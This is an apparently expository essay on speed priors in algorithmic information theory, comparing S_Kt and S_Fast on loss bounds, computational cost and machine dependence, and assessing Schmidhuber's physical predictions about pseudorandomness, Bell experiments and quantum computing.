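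The best program for a typical random string of 1,000 bits contains a literal copy of the string. If that program is 1,020 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps, its weight is 2^(-1030) under S_Kt and 2^(-2050) under S_Fast. The prime therefore gets more weight than the random string by a factor of 2^430 under S_Kt, 2^920 under M and 2^1350 under S_Fast. Here S_Fast favours the string with the short description even more strongly than M does, although M does not penalise the prime's 2^500 steps.

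A cruder way to combine length and time is to set a time limit and then consider only length. Lu and Oliveira define such a measure, K^t, as the length of the shortest program that prints x within a fixed time limit, such as n³ steps for a string of n bits. In the first example above, a limit of 2^20 steps would exclude A, while under a limit of 2^30 A would win because it is shorter. With a speed prior, nobody has to choose a limit in advance.

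### Why S_Kt is a speed prior

Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt has both of the properties that define a speed prior. For the 1/t bound on data that need more than t steps, let C_t be the set of strings that no program prints within t steps, although some program prints each of their shorter beginnings in that time. Every string that needs more than t steps starts with a member of C_t, and no member is the beginning of another, so the members' probabilities add up to the total probability of data that need more than t steps.

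Every program for a member of C_t takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^(-|p|)/t. None of these programs is the beginning of another, so the terms 2^(-|p|) add up to at most 1. The total probability is therefore at most 1/t.

The other property is that only the fastest programs count in the long run. The proof is the one for S_Fast with a single charge for length. If the fast program has l bits and takes at most f(n) steps, and the slow programs take at least g(n) steps, where g(n) grows faster than f(n), the slow programs contribute at most 1/g(n) in total and the fast one at least 2^(-l)/f(n). Hence

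slow contribution / fast contribution ≤ 2^l × f(n)/g(n),

which tends to zero. The corresponding bound for S_Fast has 2^(2l+1) in place of 2^l. For a 20-bit program and running times of n² and n³, the S_Kt bound falls below 1 per cent at about 13 megabytes of data, compared with 27 terabytes for S_Fast.

These proofs work for any prior that gives each program the weight 2^(-a|p|)/t^b, where a and b are at least 1. S_Kt is the case a = 1 and b = 1, and S_Fast is, up to a constant factor, the case a = 2 and b = 1. The two properties therefore don't determine how much running time a bit should be worth. Baez and Stay likewise treat Kolmogorov's and Levin's complexities as two points on a continuum of measures that combine length and log running time. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay from the AI safety literature, uses "speed prior" for a class of priors, some of which measure time by the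 slowest input and others by the average over inputs.

### Changing the machine

With M, changing the universal machine changes probabilities by at most a constant factor, which depends on the length of the interpreter. Speed priors also penalize the time the interpreter takes. Suppose machine U runs machine V's programs through a c-bit interpreter, and an l-bit program that takes t steps on V takes t² steps on U. Under S_Kt, the program has weight 2^(-l)/t on V, and its counterpart on U has weight 2^(-l-c)/t², which is smaller by a factor of 2^c × t. This factor grows with the running time. For a program that takes 2^30 steps on V, the slowdown alone reduces the weight by a factor of about a billion. Under S_Fast, the interpreter's length counts twice, so the factor is 2^(2c) × t.

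A quadratic slowdown can arise when a machine with one work tape imitates a machine with several. It stores the contents of all the tapes on one, so its head may have to cross everything written so far to carry out a single step of the other machine. After t steps, that distance can be of order t, so the whole imitation can take on the order of t² steps. Filan and colleagues assume only that the slowdown is polynomial, meaning that t steps become at most some fixed power of t.

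Choosing a good reference machine reduces the problem. Lu and Oliveira call a machine time-optimal if, for every program that runs for t steps on any other machine, it has an equivalent program that is at most c bits longer and takes at most c × t × log t steps, where c depends only on the other machine. Such machines exist, and for a program of 2^30 steps they reduce the factor that grows with time from about a billion to about 30. This limits how far the time-optimal machine's prior can fall below another machine's, but not how far the other machine's prior can fall below the time-optimal one's. If both machines are time-optimal, their priors agree to within roughly a logarithmic factor in both directions.

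*Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) finds a similar dependence for a related quantity, the shortest time in which a program of nearly minimal length can print a string x. Changing the machine alters this time by at most a factor polynomial in n, the length of x. It is still not known whether a factor of order n log n is enough for natural classes of machines.

Schmidhuber nevertheless remarks, without giving a proof, that if GUESS running on some machine produced our universe, the true distribution is "not essentially different" from the one we would estimate using our own machine. This is correct if each machine can imitate the other with a constant slowdown, because the two priors then differ by at most a constant factor. But this is a strong assumption. For the analysis in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter has to assume that his machine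 can simulate programs without any loss of speed, and he measures every running time on the same machine model.

With a quadratic slowdown, the remark fails even for the postulate on which Schmidhuber built his prior. Suppose the universe's machine V needs up to s² steps to imitate s steps of our machine U. Under V's version of S_Kt, the data that V cannot compute in a million steps have a total probability of at most one in a million. We know only that U needs more than 1,000 steps for the same data, so under U's version we can only say that their total probability is at most one in a thousand.

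The choice of machine can also determine which program the prior favors in the long run. Suppose program A takes n^1.5 steps on both machines, while program B takes n steps on V and n² on U. As n grows, the prior favors B over A on V by a factor that increases without limit, and favors A over B in the same way on U. The effect of changing the machine therefore grows with more data, whereas under M it never exceeds a fixed factor.

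I think the best defence of Schmidhuber's remark is that a polynomial factor is much smaller on a logarithmic scale. A factor of n³ is only 3 log2(n) bits, or about 60 bits for a million bits of data, and the loss bounds for speed priors tolerate a penalty of that size. The remark is therefore defensible for polynomial slowdowns if "not essentially different" means that a predictor using the wrong machine still does well on average.

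Even this defence relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can efficiently simulate any realistic model of computation. As *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* points out, quantum computers may refute the thesis. Nobody knows how to simulate them on ordinary machines with only a polynomial slowdown. If the universe's machine were a quantum computer and ours were not, t steps on its machine might take 2^t steps on ours, and the penalty in bits would then grow in proportion to t rather than log t.

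## How well the speed priors predict and what they cost to compute

Schmidhuber proved that an algorithm can approximate his prior, but he did not estimate the algorithm's running time. The only known bound on the prior's errors applied to data drawn from a similar prior. Filan and colleagues were the first to prove a more general bound and to study how much computation a speed prior requires. S_Kt, which penalises program length once, has the stronger guarantee on its predictions, but S_Fast, which penalises length twice, requires less computation.

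### Loss and the sources that the theorem covers

At each step, a predictor guesses the next bit and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the guess and the actual bit. Under 0-1 loss, an error adds 1 and a correct guess adds 0, so the total loss is the number of errors. Other loss functions can assign a greater loss to missing a fire than to raising a false alarm. A predictor that uses a prior chooses the guess with the lowest expected loss under that prior. Filan and colleagues compare this predictor with an informed one, which knows the true distribution μ and minimizes expected loss under μ.

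Their theorem covers every μ that is estimable in polynomial time. That is, some program, given any string x, prints a fraction within a constant factor of μ(x), and its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of x. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten qualifies, because a string with a heads and b tails has probability 9^a / 10^(a+b), which is easy to compute. A coin whose probability of heads is 1/√2 also qualifies. No fraction equals 1/√2, but a program can stay within a constant factor by rounding the bias more finely with each toss.

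Some sources that produce data quickly do not seem to qualify. For example, a source might pick a random key, which gets longer as the data grow, and use it to print the output of a cipher. A program that computes the probability of a given string may have to search through all the keys.

For estimable sources, Filan and colleagues prove that the S_Kt predictor's expected loss over n bits exceeds the informed predictor's by at most

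2D + 2√(L × D).

L is the informed predictor's expected loss. D is the relative entropy, the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), where x is the first n bits. It measures how much less probability S_Kt gives the data than μ does, and it grows no faster than a constant times log n. If M replaces S_Kt, D stays below a constant.

Over a million tosses of the biased coin, the informed predictor always guesses heads and makes about 100,000 errors. If D is 90, the S_Kt predictor makes at most 180 + 2√(9,000,000) = 6,180 more errors. This excess grows at most like √(n log n), where n is the number of tosses, so the excess per toss tends to zero.

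### The proof through a decoding machine

S_Kt is a sum over programs that print particular strings, while μ is a probability distribution. The proof connects them by building a machine that turns programs into samples from μ and assigns short programs to likely strings.

For example, a source might print 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, independently each time. The machine assigns the interval from 0 to 3/4 to the output 0 and the interval from 3/4 to 1 to the output 1. It treats its program as the binary expansion of a number. If the first program bit is 0, the number lies between 0 and 1/2, inside the interval for 0, so the machine prints a 0. It then divides that interval in the same proportions, which gives the output 00 the part from 0 to 9/16. The number lies in that part too, so the machine prints a second 0 before it reads another program bit. The machine prints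 a 1 first only if its program starts with 11.

The interval for a string x has width μ(x). Every interval contains some program's interval at least a quarter as wide, so x has a program at most 2 bits longer than -log2 μ(x). For example, a string of probability 2^(-500) has a program of at most 502 bits.

The machine is also fast. To print n bits it computes 2n probabilities, each in polynomial time, and reads its program once. The reference machine can imitate it with a fixed number of extra program bits and a polynomial slowdown. Dividing the program's weight by its running time therefore gives

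S_Kt(x) ≥ c × μ(x) / g(n),

where g is a polynomial, and both c and g depend on μ. (If μ is only estimable, the machine uses the approximating fractions, and c absorbs the difference.) This is the dominance property of M with a polynomial where M has a constant. A bound that Hutter had proved for M, and that holds for any prior, then turns the inequality into the theorem.

The penalty on time raises D only slightly because D depends on the logarithm of g. If the imitation needs 50 extra bits and n^4 steps, D is about 50 ln 2 + 4 ln n, or 90 for a million bits, the value in the coin example. An exponential factor would be useless because even the fair-coin distribution, which never learns from the data, gives every n-bit string at least 2^(-n) times its probability under any μ.

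### Why the proof fails for S_Fast on random data

S_Fast penalises a program's length twice, so the same argument shows only that S_Fast(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. The resulting bound on the logarithm of μ(x)/S_Fast(x) has an extra term, -ln μ(x), whose expected value is the entropy of the data. For n fair coin flips, the entropy is n ln 2.

For a coin with 90 per cent heads, the entropy of n tosses is about 0.325n nats. With this value, the formula allows more than a million extra errors in a million tosses, so it sets no useful limit. When μ is deterministic, the data have probability 1 and no entropy, so this problem does not arise.

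Filan and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for S_Fast, although the failure of this proof does not show that S_Fast predicts badly. S_Fast could be overconfident. By a rough calculation, if S_Fast(x) behaves like μ(x)², it turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of heads into 81 to 1. This does no harm under 0-1 loss, because heads is still the better guess.

Now let the loss be 1 for a missed tail and 0.05 for a false prediction of tails. Always guessing tails gives an average loss of 0.045 per toss, and always guessing heads gives 0.1, so the informed predictor guesses tails. At odds of 81 to 1 on heads, the average loss from guessing heads seems to be only 1/82, so the S_Fast predictor would keep guessing heads forever and its excess loss would grow in proportion to n. This argument is heuristic, since S_Fast need not follow μ² closely at every step.

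### Counting errors on a deterministic sequence

Filan and colleagues prove that S_Fast also has a loss of order log n on deterministic sequences that a program computes in polynomial time. The informed predictor makes no errors here, so L is zero and the bound reduces to 2D. Since μ(x) is 1, D is the negative natural logarithm of the prior probability of the data.

Suppose a 30-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, and n is one million. The program takes 10^12 steps, so S_Kt(x) is at least 2^(-30)/10^12. The bound on errors is twice the negative natural logarithm of S_Kt(x), which is at most 2 × (30 ln 2 + 12 ln 10), or about 97. Under S_Fast, the first term is 60 ln 2 instead of 30 ln 2.

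| Prior | Probability of the data is at least | Errors allowed by 2D | Errors allowed by halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(-30) | 42 | 30 |
| S_Kt | 2^(-30)/10^12 | 97 | 69 |
| S_Fast | 2^(-60)/10^12 | 138 | 99 |

The last column uses the simpler argument given earlier for M, that each error at least halves the probability of the data so far. Both columns give upper limits, and the predictors may do much better.

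With a billion bits, the same program takes 10^18 steps, and the 2D bounds rise to about 125 for S_Kt and 166 for S_Fast. A thousand times as much data therefore adds only about 28 errors to each of these bounds, while the bound for M stays at 42.

The 2D bound for S_Kt remains useful for some programs that take more than polynomial time. For example, a 30-bit program that takes 2^√n steps needs 2^1000 steps for a million bits. The bound is then about 1,430 errors, a small fraction of a million. If the program takes 2^n steps, the bound exceeds n and is too weak to be useful, although M still makes at most 42 errors.

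### The cost of an approximation

One can approximate either prior by running the phases of FAST until the remaining weight is negligible. The computation time depends on how many phases this takes.

Phases after phase k add at most 2^(-k) to S_Fast(x). If x has n bits, S_Fast(x) is at least 2^(-2n) divided by a polynomial, because one of the programs that output x simply contains a copy of it. Approximating S_Fast(x) therefore takes about 2n phases, plus a number that grows with log n and with the accuracy required. Since phase k takes about 2^k steps, the whole computation takes about 4^n steps times a polynomial. For 100 bits, 4^n alone is more than 10^60.

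For S_Kt, the programs that remain after phase k either need more than 2^k steps or have more than k bits. Those that need more than 2^k steps contribute at most 2^(-k). A program longer than k bits must run for more than k steps, because the machine has to read it, but it may need hardly any more. Filan and colleagues can therefore bound the total weight of the long programs only by 1/(k+1). This bound falls so slowly that the number of phases may have to grow exponentially with n, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases.

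For instance, suppose that the main program for a 20-bit string has 20 bits and takes 2^10 steps. Its weight under S_Fast is 2^(-50), and 57 phases, which take fewer than 2^58 steps (about 3 × 10^17) in total, give an accuracy of 1 per cent. Its weight under S_Kt is 2^(-30), but the same accuracy requires about 2 × 10^11 phases, the last of which takes around 2^(2 × 10^11) steps.

An algorithm that tosses coins can avoid most of this computation. It repeatedly runs the machine on random bits, recording 1/t if the machine prints x after t steps and 0 otherwise. The average of these records is S_Kt(x). Runs longer than 100/S_Kt(x) steps contribute at most 1 per cent of it, so the algorithm can cut them off. About 10,000/S_Kt(x) runs then give a typical sampling error of 1 per cent or less. For the 20-bit string, this takes at most about 10^24 steps. Sampling takes time exponential in n, while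 the phase method takes doubly exponential time, but the sampled estimate is only probably accurate. The theorems of Filan and colleagues concern deterministic algorithms.

Both priors take fewer steps to compute when some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, because the data then have a much higher probability than 2^(-n). If the program has l bits and takes f(n) steps, the phases needed for S_Fast take about 2^(2l) × f(n) steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor and the extra steps needed for accuracy. This is polynomial in n, but the constant can be huge. In the example with the 30-bit program and a million bits, an accuracy of 1 per cent requires 107 phases and up to 3 × 10^32 steps, which would take about ten million years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second. For S_Kt, the number of phases is polynomial in n, so the number of steps is exponential.

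A prediction also requires the probability of the wrong continuation. One program that outputs this continuation runs the original program until it has printed n bits, then prints the opposite bit. Storing n in this program takes about 2 log2(n) bits. This multiplies the computation time for S_Fast by roughly n^4, so the total is still polynomial.

### A sequence that defeats any fast approximation

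Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can approximate these priors in polynomial time for every string, by adapting the argument that shows M to be incomputable. If such an algorithm existed for S_Kt, we could use it to build a sequence by always choosing the bit with the lower estimated probability. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, since each new bit requires only two more estimates. The loss theorem covers such sequences and also applies to any close approximation of S_Kt, so a predictor that uses the approximation should make only about log n errors. But by construction it makes an error at every step, which is a contradiction.

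The final inequality in the corresponding proof for S_Fast holds only if the approximation error is below 50 per cent, but a direct calculation covers any error below 100 per cent for both priors. If the estimates are within 10 per cent of the true values, the bit with the lower estimate can have at most 55 per cent of the probability of the data so far. The sequence always continues with that bit, so its first 1,000 bits have a probability of at most 0.55^1000, which is less than 10^(-259). But if a 200-bit program prints the first n bits in n^10 steps, S_Kt gives those 1,000 bits a probability of at least 10^(-91), and S_Fast at least 10^(-151), which is a contradiction. For other program lengths and polynomials, the contradiction appears at some larger n. The error must be below 100 per cent because 0 would otherwise count as an approximation of every value.

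| | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Sources with a useful loss bound | All that are estimable in polynomial time | Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time |
| Time to approximate any string | At most doubly exponential | At most exponential |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | At most exponential | Polynomial |
| Polynomial-time approximation for all strings | Impossible | Impossible |

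The last two entries for S_Fast are compatible. For each polynomial-time sequence, some polynomial bounds the time needed to compute S_Fast along it, but no single polynomial works for all such sequences.

The adversarial argument applies to any predictor that learns every sequence in a class. The predictor must be harder to compute than the sequences, because otherwise the class would contain the sequence it predicts worst. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a related result, that very powerful computable predictors must be complex even if they have unlimited computing time. The paper suggests restricting the problem, perhaps by limiting the time needed to generate the next symbol.

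### Vovk's predictor and its fixed time limit

One way around the argument is to choose the time limit in advance. Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, considered how to estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1 when the source is sufficiently simple. His definition uses two limits, both functions of the length n of the data. A source is simple if a program can compute the probability of any n-bit string within the time limit while the machine reads only a limited number of the program's bits. If the time limit is polynomial and the limit on program bits is logarithmic, a single predictor that runs in polynomial time can learn every such source. (Both limits must also be easy to compute.)

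The logarithmic limit keeps the number of candidates small. If the machine may read 3 log2(n) bits, there are about n³ possible program beginnings. For 1,000 bits of data, that is about a billion, few enough to try them all. The limit rises with n, so it eventually admits any given finite program. For example, a 30-bit program is allowed once n reaches 1,024.

A sequence built to defeat Vovk's predictor is also computable in polynomial time, but it takes longer than the chosen time limit, so it lies outside the class that the predictor is guaranteed to learn. Filan and colleagues regard the need to choose a limit as the main drawback. With a limit of n² steps, for example, there is no guarantee for a source that needs n³. S_Kt handles both sources without requiring a choice of limit, but no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it.

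### Later theories of prediction under time limits

Filan and colleagues did not know whether S_Fast predicts random sources well, whether their loss bounds can be improved, or how to narrow the gap between the upper and lower limits on computing time. They also proposed a more general prior that mixes probability distributions and discounts each one by its computing time. Their loss bounds would also hold for this prior, but how much computation the mixture needs is unknown. Since 2016, researchers have come to understand much better why this kind of prediction is hard, but they have not answered these questions.

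*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* gives a quantum algorithm that counts the programs for x and achieves a quadratic speed-up on the paper's finite version of S_Fast. A search through 2^40 programs would then take on the order of 2^20 steps, so the running time is still exponential. A second algorithm is exponentially faster than the classical method but less accurate. The probabilities are often so small that the error exceeds the result unless the computation is repeated very many times. According to the paper, an exponential speed-up without this loss of accuracy is unlikely, because computing the prior is closely related to counting problems that are thought to be very hard.

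Most of the progress has come from complexity theory and concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from coin flips. Suppose a generator program and its seed take 200 bits together and print a million bits in 10^12 steps. The S_Kt predictor would make at most about 330 errors on the output, while a polynomial-time predictor would get about half the bits wrong, or some 500,000. A pseudorandom generator therefore defeats all efficient predictors, not just one particular predictor as the adversarial sequence of Filan and colleagues does.

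Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this difference to define what a learner with limited time can extract from data. From the models that run within a fixed time limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data encoded with it. The first length is the epiplexity, and the second is the time-bounded entropy. The output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, although its Levin complexity (Kt) is low, so a low Kt does not imply that an efficient learner can find the pattern. However, epiplexity measures the information in data and does not yield a loss bound for a speed prior.

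Russell Impagliazzo and Levin claimed in 1990 that efficient universal prediction is possible on average if and only if one-way functions do not exist, but they published no full proof. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) develops the idea into a framework for learning algorithms in a world without one-way functions. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) also ties the existence of one-way functions to whether time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute on average.

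Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, go beyond the average case. They assume that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for every string. This is a strong assumption, because it would imply that one-way functions do not exist. Under this assumption, given a time limit t and a limit s on the length of the source's program, their predictor runs in time polynomial in t. Its predicted probabilities are close to the true ones at almost all positions in the sequence, provided that the sequence is longer than a length proportional to s.

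They also describe a predictor that needs no unproven assumption. If any polynomial-time algorithm predicts a source's next bits to within a constant accuracy, so does theirs. It splits the data into short blocks and gives the earlier blocks to randomly chosen programs as input. It then keeps only the programs whose output agrees with the latest block. Because that block is short, finding such a program doesn't take long. This predictor may be the closest yet to a practical counterpart of universal induction, although they concede that a huge constant factor may make it too slow to use. The user must also choose the exponent of the running time to suit the source, much as with Vovk's predictor.

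These results fix a time limit, but they are closely related to S_Kt. Mixing the universal distributions that stop every program after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on steps, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, gives S_Kt to within a factor of 2. This is because a program that takes t steps contributes to every distribution whose limit is at least t, and those distributions' weights add up to between 1/t and 2/t. An efficient predictor for each fixed limit still would not give an efficient way to compute S_Kt, because the mixture has no largest limit.

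*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by predicting labels for observations rather than the observations themselves. For example, the learner might see a series of weather readings and predict for each whether a river will flood. The observations can come from any unknown process that a program can simulate within a chosen polynomial time limit, and the labels follow a fixed rule from a known class. The learner's average error rate tends to zero, even if the observations are unpredictable. The learner's running time is polynomial in the number of observations, with an exponent that grows with the flexibility of the class of rules.

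The learner only needs samples from a universal distribution with a time limit, which are easy to draw by running random programs, as GUESS does for S_Fast. But predicting the weather would require samples that continue the readings already seen, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can produce such samples in general. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) finds a similar barrier for data made up of quantum states, under a cryptographic assumption suited to quantum computers.

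*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys this field and describes its theory as "far from complete". One obstacle is that a basic law of Kolmogorov complexity fails in general under time limits. The law is that the information in a pair of strings equals the information in one string plus what the other adds, up to a small error, whichever string comes first. With a time limit, the order can matter a great deal. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard.

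Other work tries to reduce the constant factor of Levin search, which is 2^l for a solution program of l bits. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, show that earlier data can speed up such a search by a factor of at most 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. Twenty shared bits could make the search about a million times faster. Their theory applies to tasks with a checker, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes given tests. A sequence predictor has no such checker, because its guess can't be checked until the next bit arrives.

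## Whether the world's data are cheap to compute

The loss bound of Filan and colleagues covers sources that are estimable in polynomial time, so it applies to real observations only if the world is such a source. Schmidhuber argues that the whole universe is fast to compute, and he derives several predictions from this that most physicists would reject.

### A programmer with a limited budget

Schmidhuber at first assumed that computing time did not matter. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every computable universe on one big computer. Running them all takes only a very short program, while a program for one particular universe, with its own history of noise, is usually very long. The programmer is in no hurry, and creatures inside a universe cannot notice how many instructions the machine needs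 for one of their seconds. Schmidhuber therefore weighted universes by program length alone, as M does.

By 2000, Schmidhuber assumed that the programmer had limited resources, and he reasoned that anyone simulating all universes under that limit would choose FAST. An observer in one of these universes doesn't know which phase is running, but she can assume that very late phases are unlikely, because a programmer becomes less willing to continue as the required computation grows. She should therefore expect to live in a universe that FAST reaches early.

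The argument depends on FAST stopping. FAST restarts every program in each phase, so a history that first appears in phase 10 has run 991 times by the end of phase 1,000, and a history that first appears in phase 20 has run 981 times. If FAST ran forever, the faster history would lose its advantage. The preference for fast universes comes from the assumption that the run may end soon. We cannot learn the size of the programmer's computing budget from inside the universe, and Schmidhuber allows that the budget may exceed anything possible in ours.

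*Speed Prior*, a lecture published by Serious Science, also appeals to experience. Most data generated on a personal computer take microseconds to compute, some take seconds, and very few take days. This is true, but it reflects what people choose to run on such machines. The photographs on the same computer came from a camera, and the disputed question is how long it would take to compute them from the laws of physics.

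The online discussion *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance* contains two conflicting intuitions. One is that running time is irrelevant, so quantum mechanics deserves no penalty relative to classical physics. The other is that if a program simulates two people and spends twice as much computation on the second, the first should "in some sense exist twice as much". It is hard to see how to decide between these intuitions directly, so their predictions matter.

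### Short futures

Under the speed prior, the probability that the universe's history continues into the next phase of FAST is at most 50 per cent. Schmidhuber infers that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far with probability at most 2^(-n). The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the probability that it reaches 14 trillion years, roughly 2^10 times its present age, is at most one in a thousand. Standard cosmology gives no reason to expect an end so soon. Schmidhuber makes an exception if early states are much harder to compute than later ones and we are still in an early state.

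The 50 per cent comes from the 1/t postulate, not from physics. A prior that fell as 1/t² would give 25 per cent, and one that fell as 1/√t would give about 71 per cent. S loses probability when a phase cuts programs off. A predictor can ignore this loss, but for this prediction Schmidhuber treats it as the chance that the world ends.

He concedes that this prediction is not verifiable. If the universe doubled its age, its inhabitants could say they had been lucky to survive and apply the same 50 per cent chance to the next doubling.

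### Randomness as the output of a generator

Schmidhuber adopts the computing pioneer Konrad Zuse's thesis that a deterministic computation produces the universe. He next predicts that a short, fast pseudorandom generator determines when neutrons decay, which physicists regard as random, and that the same generator may link neutrons that are far apart. He suggests re-examining decay data for patterns.

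This follows from the way GUESS halves its time limit at every program bit. The program for a universe with a million truly random bits would have to read them all, so it would need an initial time limit of more than 2^1,000,000 steps, which has probability less than 2^(-999,999). By contrast, a 200-bit generator that runs for 2^40 steps has a weight of about 2^(-440).

S_Kt is also a speed prior, but it does not support the same conclusion. Some programs consist of a 20-bit instruction to copy the rest of the input, followed by n arbitrary bits. If each of these 2^n programs takes about n steps, their total weight under S_Kt is 2^(-20)/n. A 200-bit pseudorandom generator that prints n bits in n steps has weight 2^(-200)/n. Both weights fall at the same rate as n grows, so true randomness never becomes improbable relative to pseudorandomness. Under S_Fast, the copying programs have a total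 weight of only 2^(-40-n)/n, which shrinks exponentially. The prediction therefore depends on penalising program length twice, which the postulate about running time doesn't require.

A participant in a mailing-list discussion raised a related objection in December 2000. Suppose the programmer's computer can duplicate itself whenever it reads a program bit, so that one copy continues with a 0 and the other with a 1. Reading a bit then no longer halves the time available. The participant argued that a speed prior based on this machine would satisfy the 1/t postulate without implying that apparent randomness is pseudorandom. Schmidhuber (2000) replied that quantum physics does not require machines more powerful than Turing machines, and that duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets. But any finite run produces only finitely many copies, and S_Kt allows randomness even on an ordinary machine.

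Schmidhuber gives several reasons why the generator might be hard to find. The second billion binary digits of π look random, although a short program computes them. Missing data can hide even a simple pattern. Someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 would not guess that the full sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The universe's program might also prevent its inhabitants from discovering the generator. If the generator is of cryptographic quality, no efficient test will detect it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against the prediction, which Schmidhuber calls verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within a time fixed in advance.

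He also predicts that algorithms relying on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well. This doesn't follow if the generator is good, because an efficient algorithm should work about as well with a generator that passes every efficient test as with true randomness.

### What Bell experiments exclude

Experiments on entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated even at a distance, narrow down what kind of generator is possible. Their logic is easiest to see in a game where two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win by giving different answers if both receive a 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise.

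No plan agreed in advance wins in all four cases. To win the three cases that include a 0, both players must give the same answer whatever they receive, but then they lose when both receive a 1. They can therefore win at most 75 per cent of the time. A shared random number, or a copy of the same pseudorandom generator, only helps them choose between such plans, so it cannot raise the limit. Players who measure entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time.

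In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation using electron spins separated by 1.3 kilometres* (2015), Hensen and colleagues ran a version of this game with electrons in two diamonds and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80 per cent. The sample was small, but other groups obtained much stronger statistical evidence with photons the same year.

These results rule out any generator whose influence travels no faster than light, including a separate generator inside each particle, provided that the experimenters' questions are independent of the particles' hidden states. The generator could still be nonlocal. A program that computes the whole universe on one machine could easily link distant particles, because places far apart in the simulated world can be next to each other in memory. Alternatively, the program could also determine the experimenters' questions and coordinate them with the particles,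 which is called superdeterminism.

Schmidhuber expects nonlocal regularities in such data, so Bell experiments do not refute him. They do pose a problem for his suggestion that many simple processors, each interacting with only a few neighbours, might compute the universe if its pseudorandom parts need no more long-distance communication than the known laws of physics do. If signals between the processors travel no faster than light, the processors face the same limit as the separated players. They can exceed 75 per cent only if the program coordinates the questions with the particles, however the experimenters choose those questions.

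Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic nonlocal theory, already reproduces the statistics of quantum experiments. But it requires the full quantum wave function, which seems to be the part that takes a lot of computation. A theory's agreement with Bell tests does not guarantee that it can be computed quickly.

### Quantum computers

The prediction about quantum computers dates from 2002 and is not in the 2000 paper. Schmidhuber writes in *The New AI* that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", essentially because it would need exponentially growing resources. The obvious way to describe n quantum bits (qubits) on an ordinary computer is to store 2^n numbers. For 50 qubits that is about 10^15 numbers, and for 300 qubits it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

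In the lecture published by Serious Science, he limits the prediction. He says that adiabatic quantum computing, which slowly changes a system so that it ends in a state encoding the answer, and the simulation of quantum systems "may work nicely", but that universal machines that break codes will not. This distinction is hard to defend, because a device that can simulate any quantum system can simulate a quantum computer breaking a code, and an ideal adiabatic computer can run any quantum algorithm with at most a polynomial slowdown.

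In *So You Think Quantum Computing Is Bunk?*, Aaronson answers a reader who thinks that a world might show quantum interference but allow no exponential speed-up. He argues that a quantum computer is conceptually just a double-slit experiment with many particles interacting in a complicated way, so a world with all the usual interference effects allows quantum computing. If he is right, the speed prior predicts that quantum mechanics itself breaks down somewhere between small experiments and large computers.

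A quantum computer can test this only if simulating it adds noticeably to the running time of the universe's entire history, because the prior penalises the total. Schmidhuber cites a limit of 10^51 operations per second per kilogram. With about 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter and 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang, that limit allows about 2^400 operations so far. If the history so far took that many steps, an experiment that adds 2^100 steps makes no noticeable difference. A 1,000-qubit computation that the universe's program simulates by brute force adds 2^1000 steps, which lowers the history's weight by a factor of about 2^600. The prior would then favour a program under which the computer fails, as long as the rule that makes it fail takes fewer than 600 extra bits under S_Kt, or 300 under S_Fast.

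(The figure of 2^400 is only a rough guess at what a cheap program might need. If the program already tracks the full quantum state of ordinary matter, the cost is vastly higher and a quantum computer adds almost nothing. The prediction needs a program that handles ordinary matter with a shortcut that fails for quantum computers.)

Experiments are well short of this scale. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2025), Google Quantum AI and its collaborators spread one protected qubit over 101 physical qubits. Each increase in the code's size reduced the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest version had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit. These results count against the idea that errors must grow as more qubits become entangled. They are weaker evidence about how much computation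 is needed to simulate quantum systems, because ordinary computers can efficiently simulate the ideal operations of this kind of code.

The group's *Observation of constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodicity* (2025) is a better test of how much computation the data require. Measurements on up to 65 qubits took about two hours, and the group estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 3.2 years to get the same result. At roughly 10^18 operations per second, that is about 10^26 operations, or 2^86. The speedup over a supercomputer is large, but 2^86 operations is negligible against a budget of 2^400. The prediction has therefore survived only because the experiments are too small to refute it.

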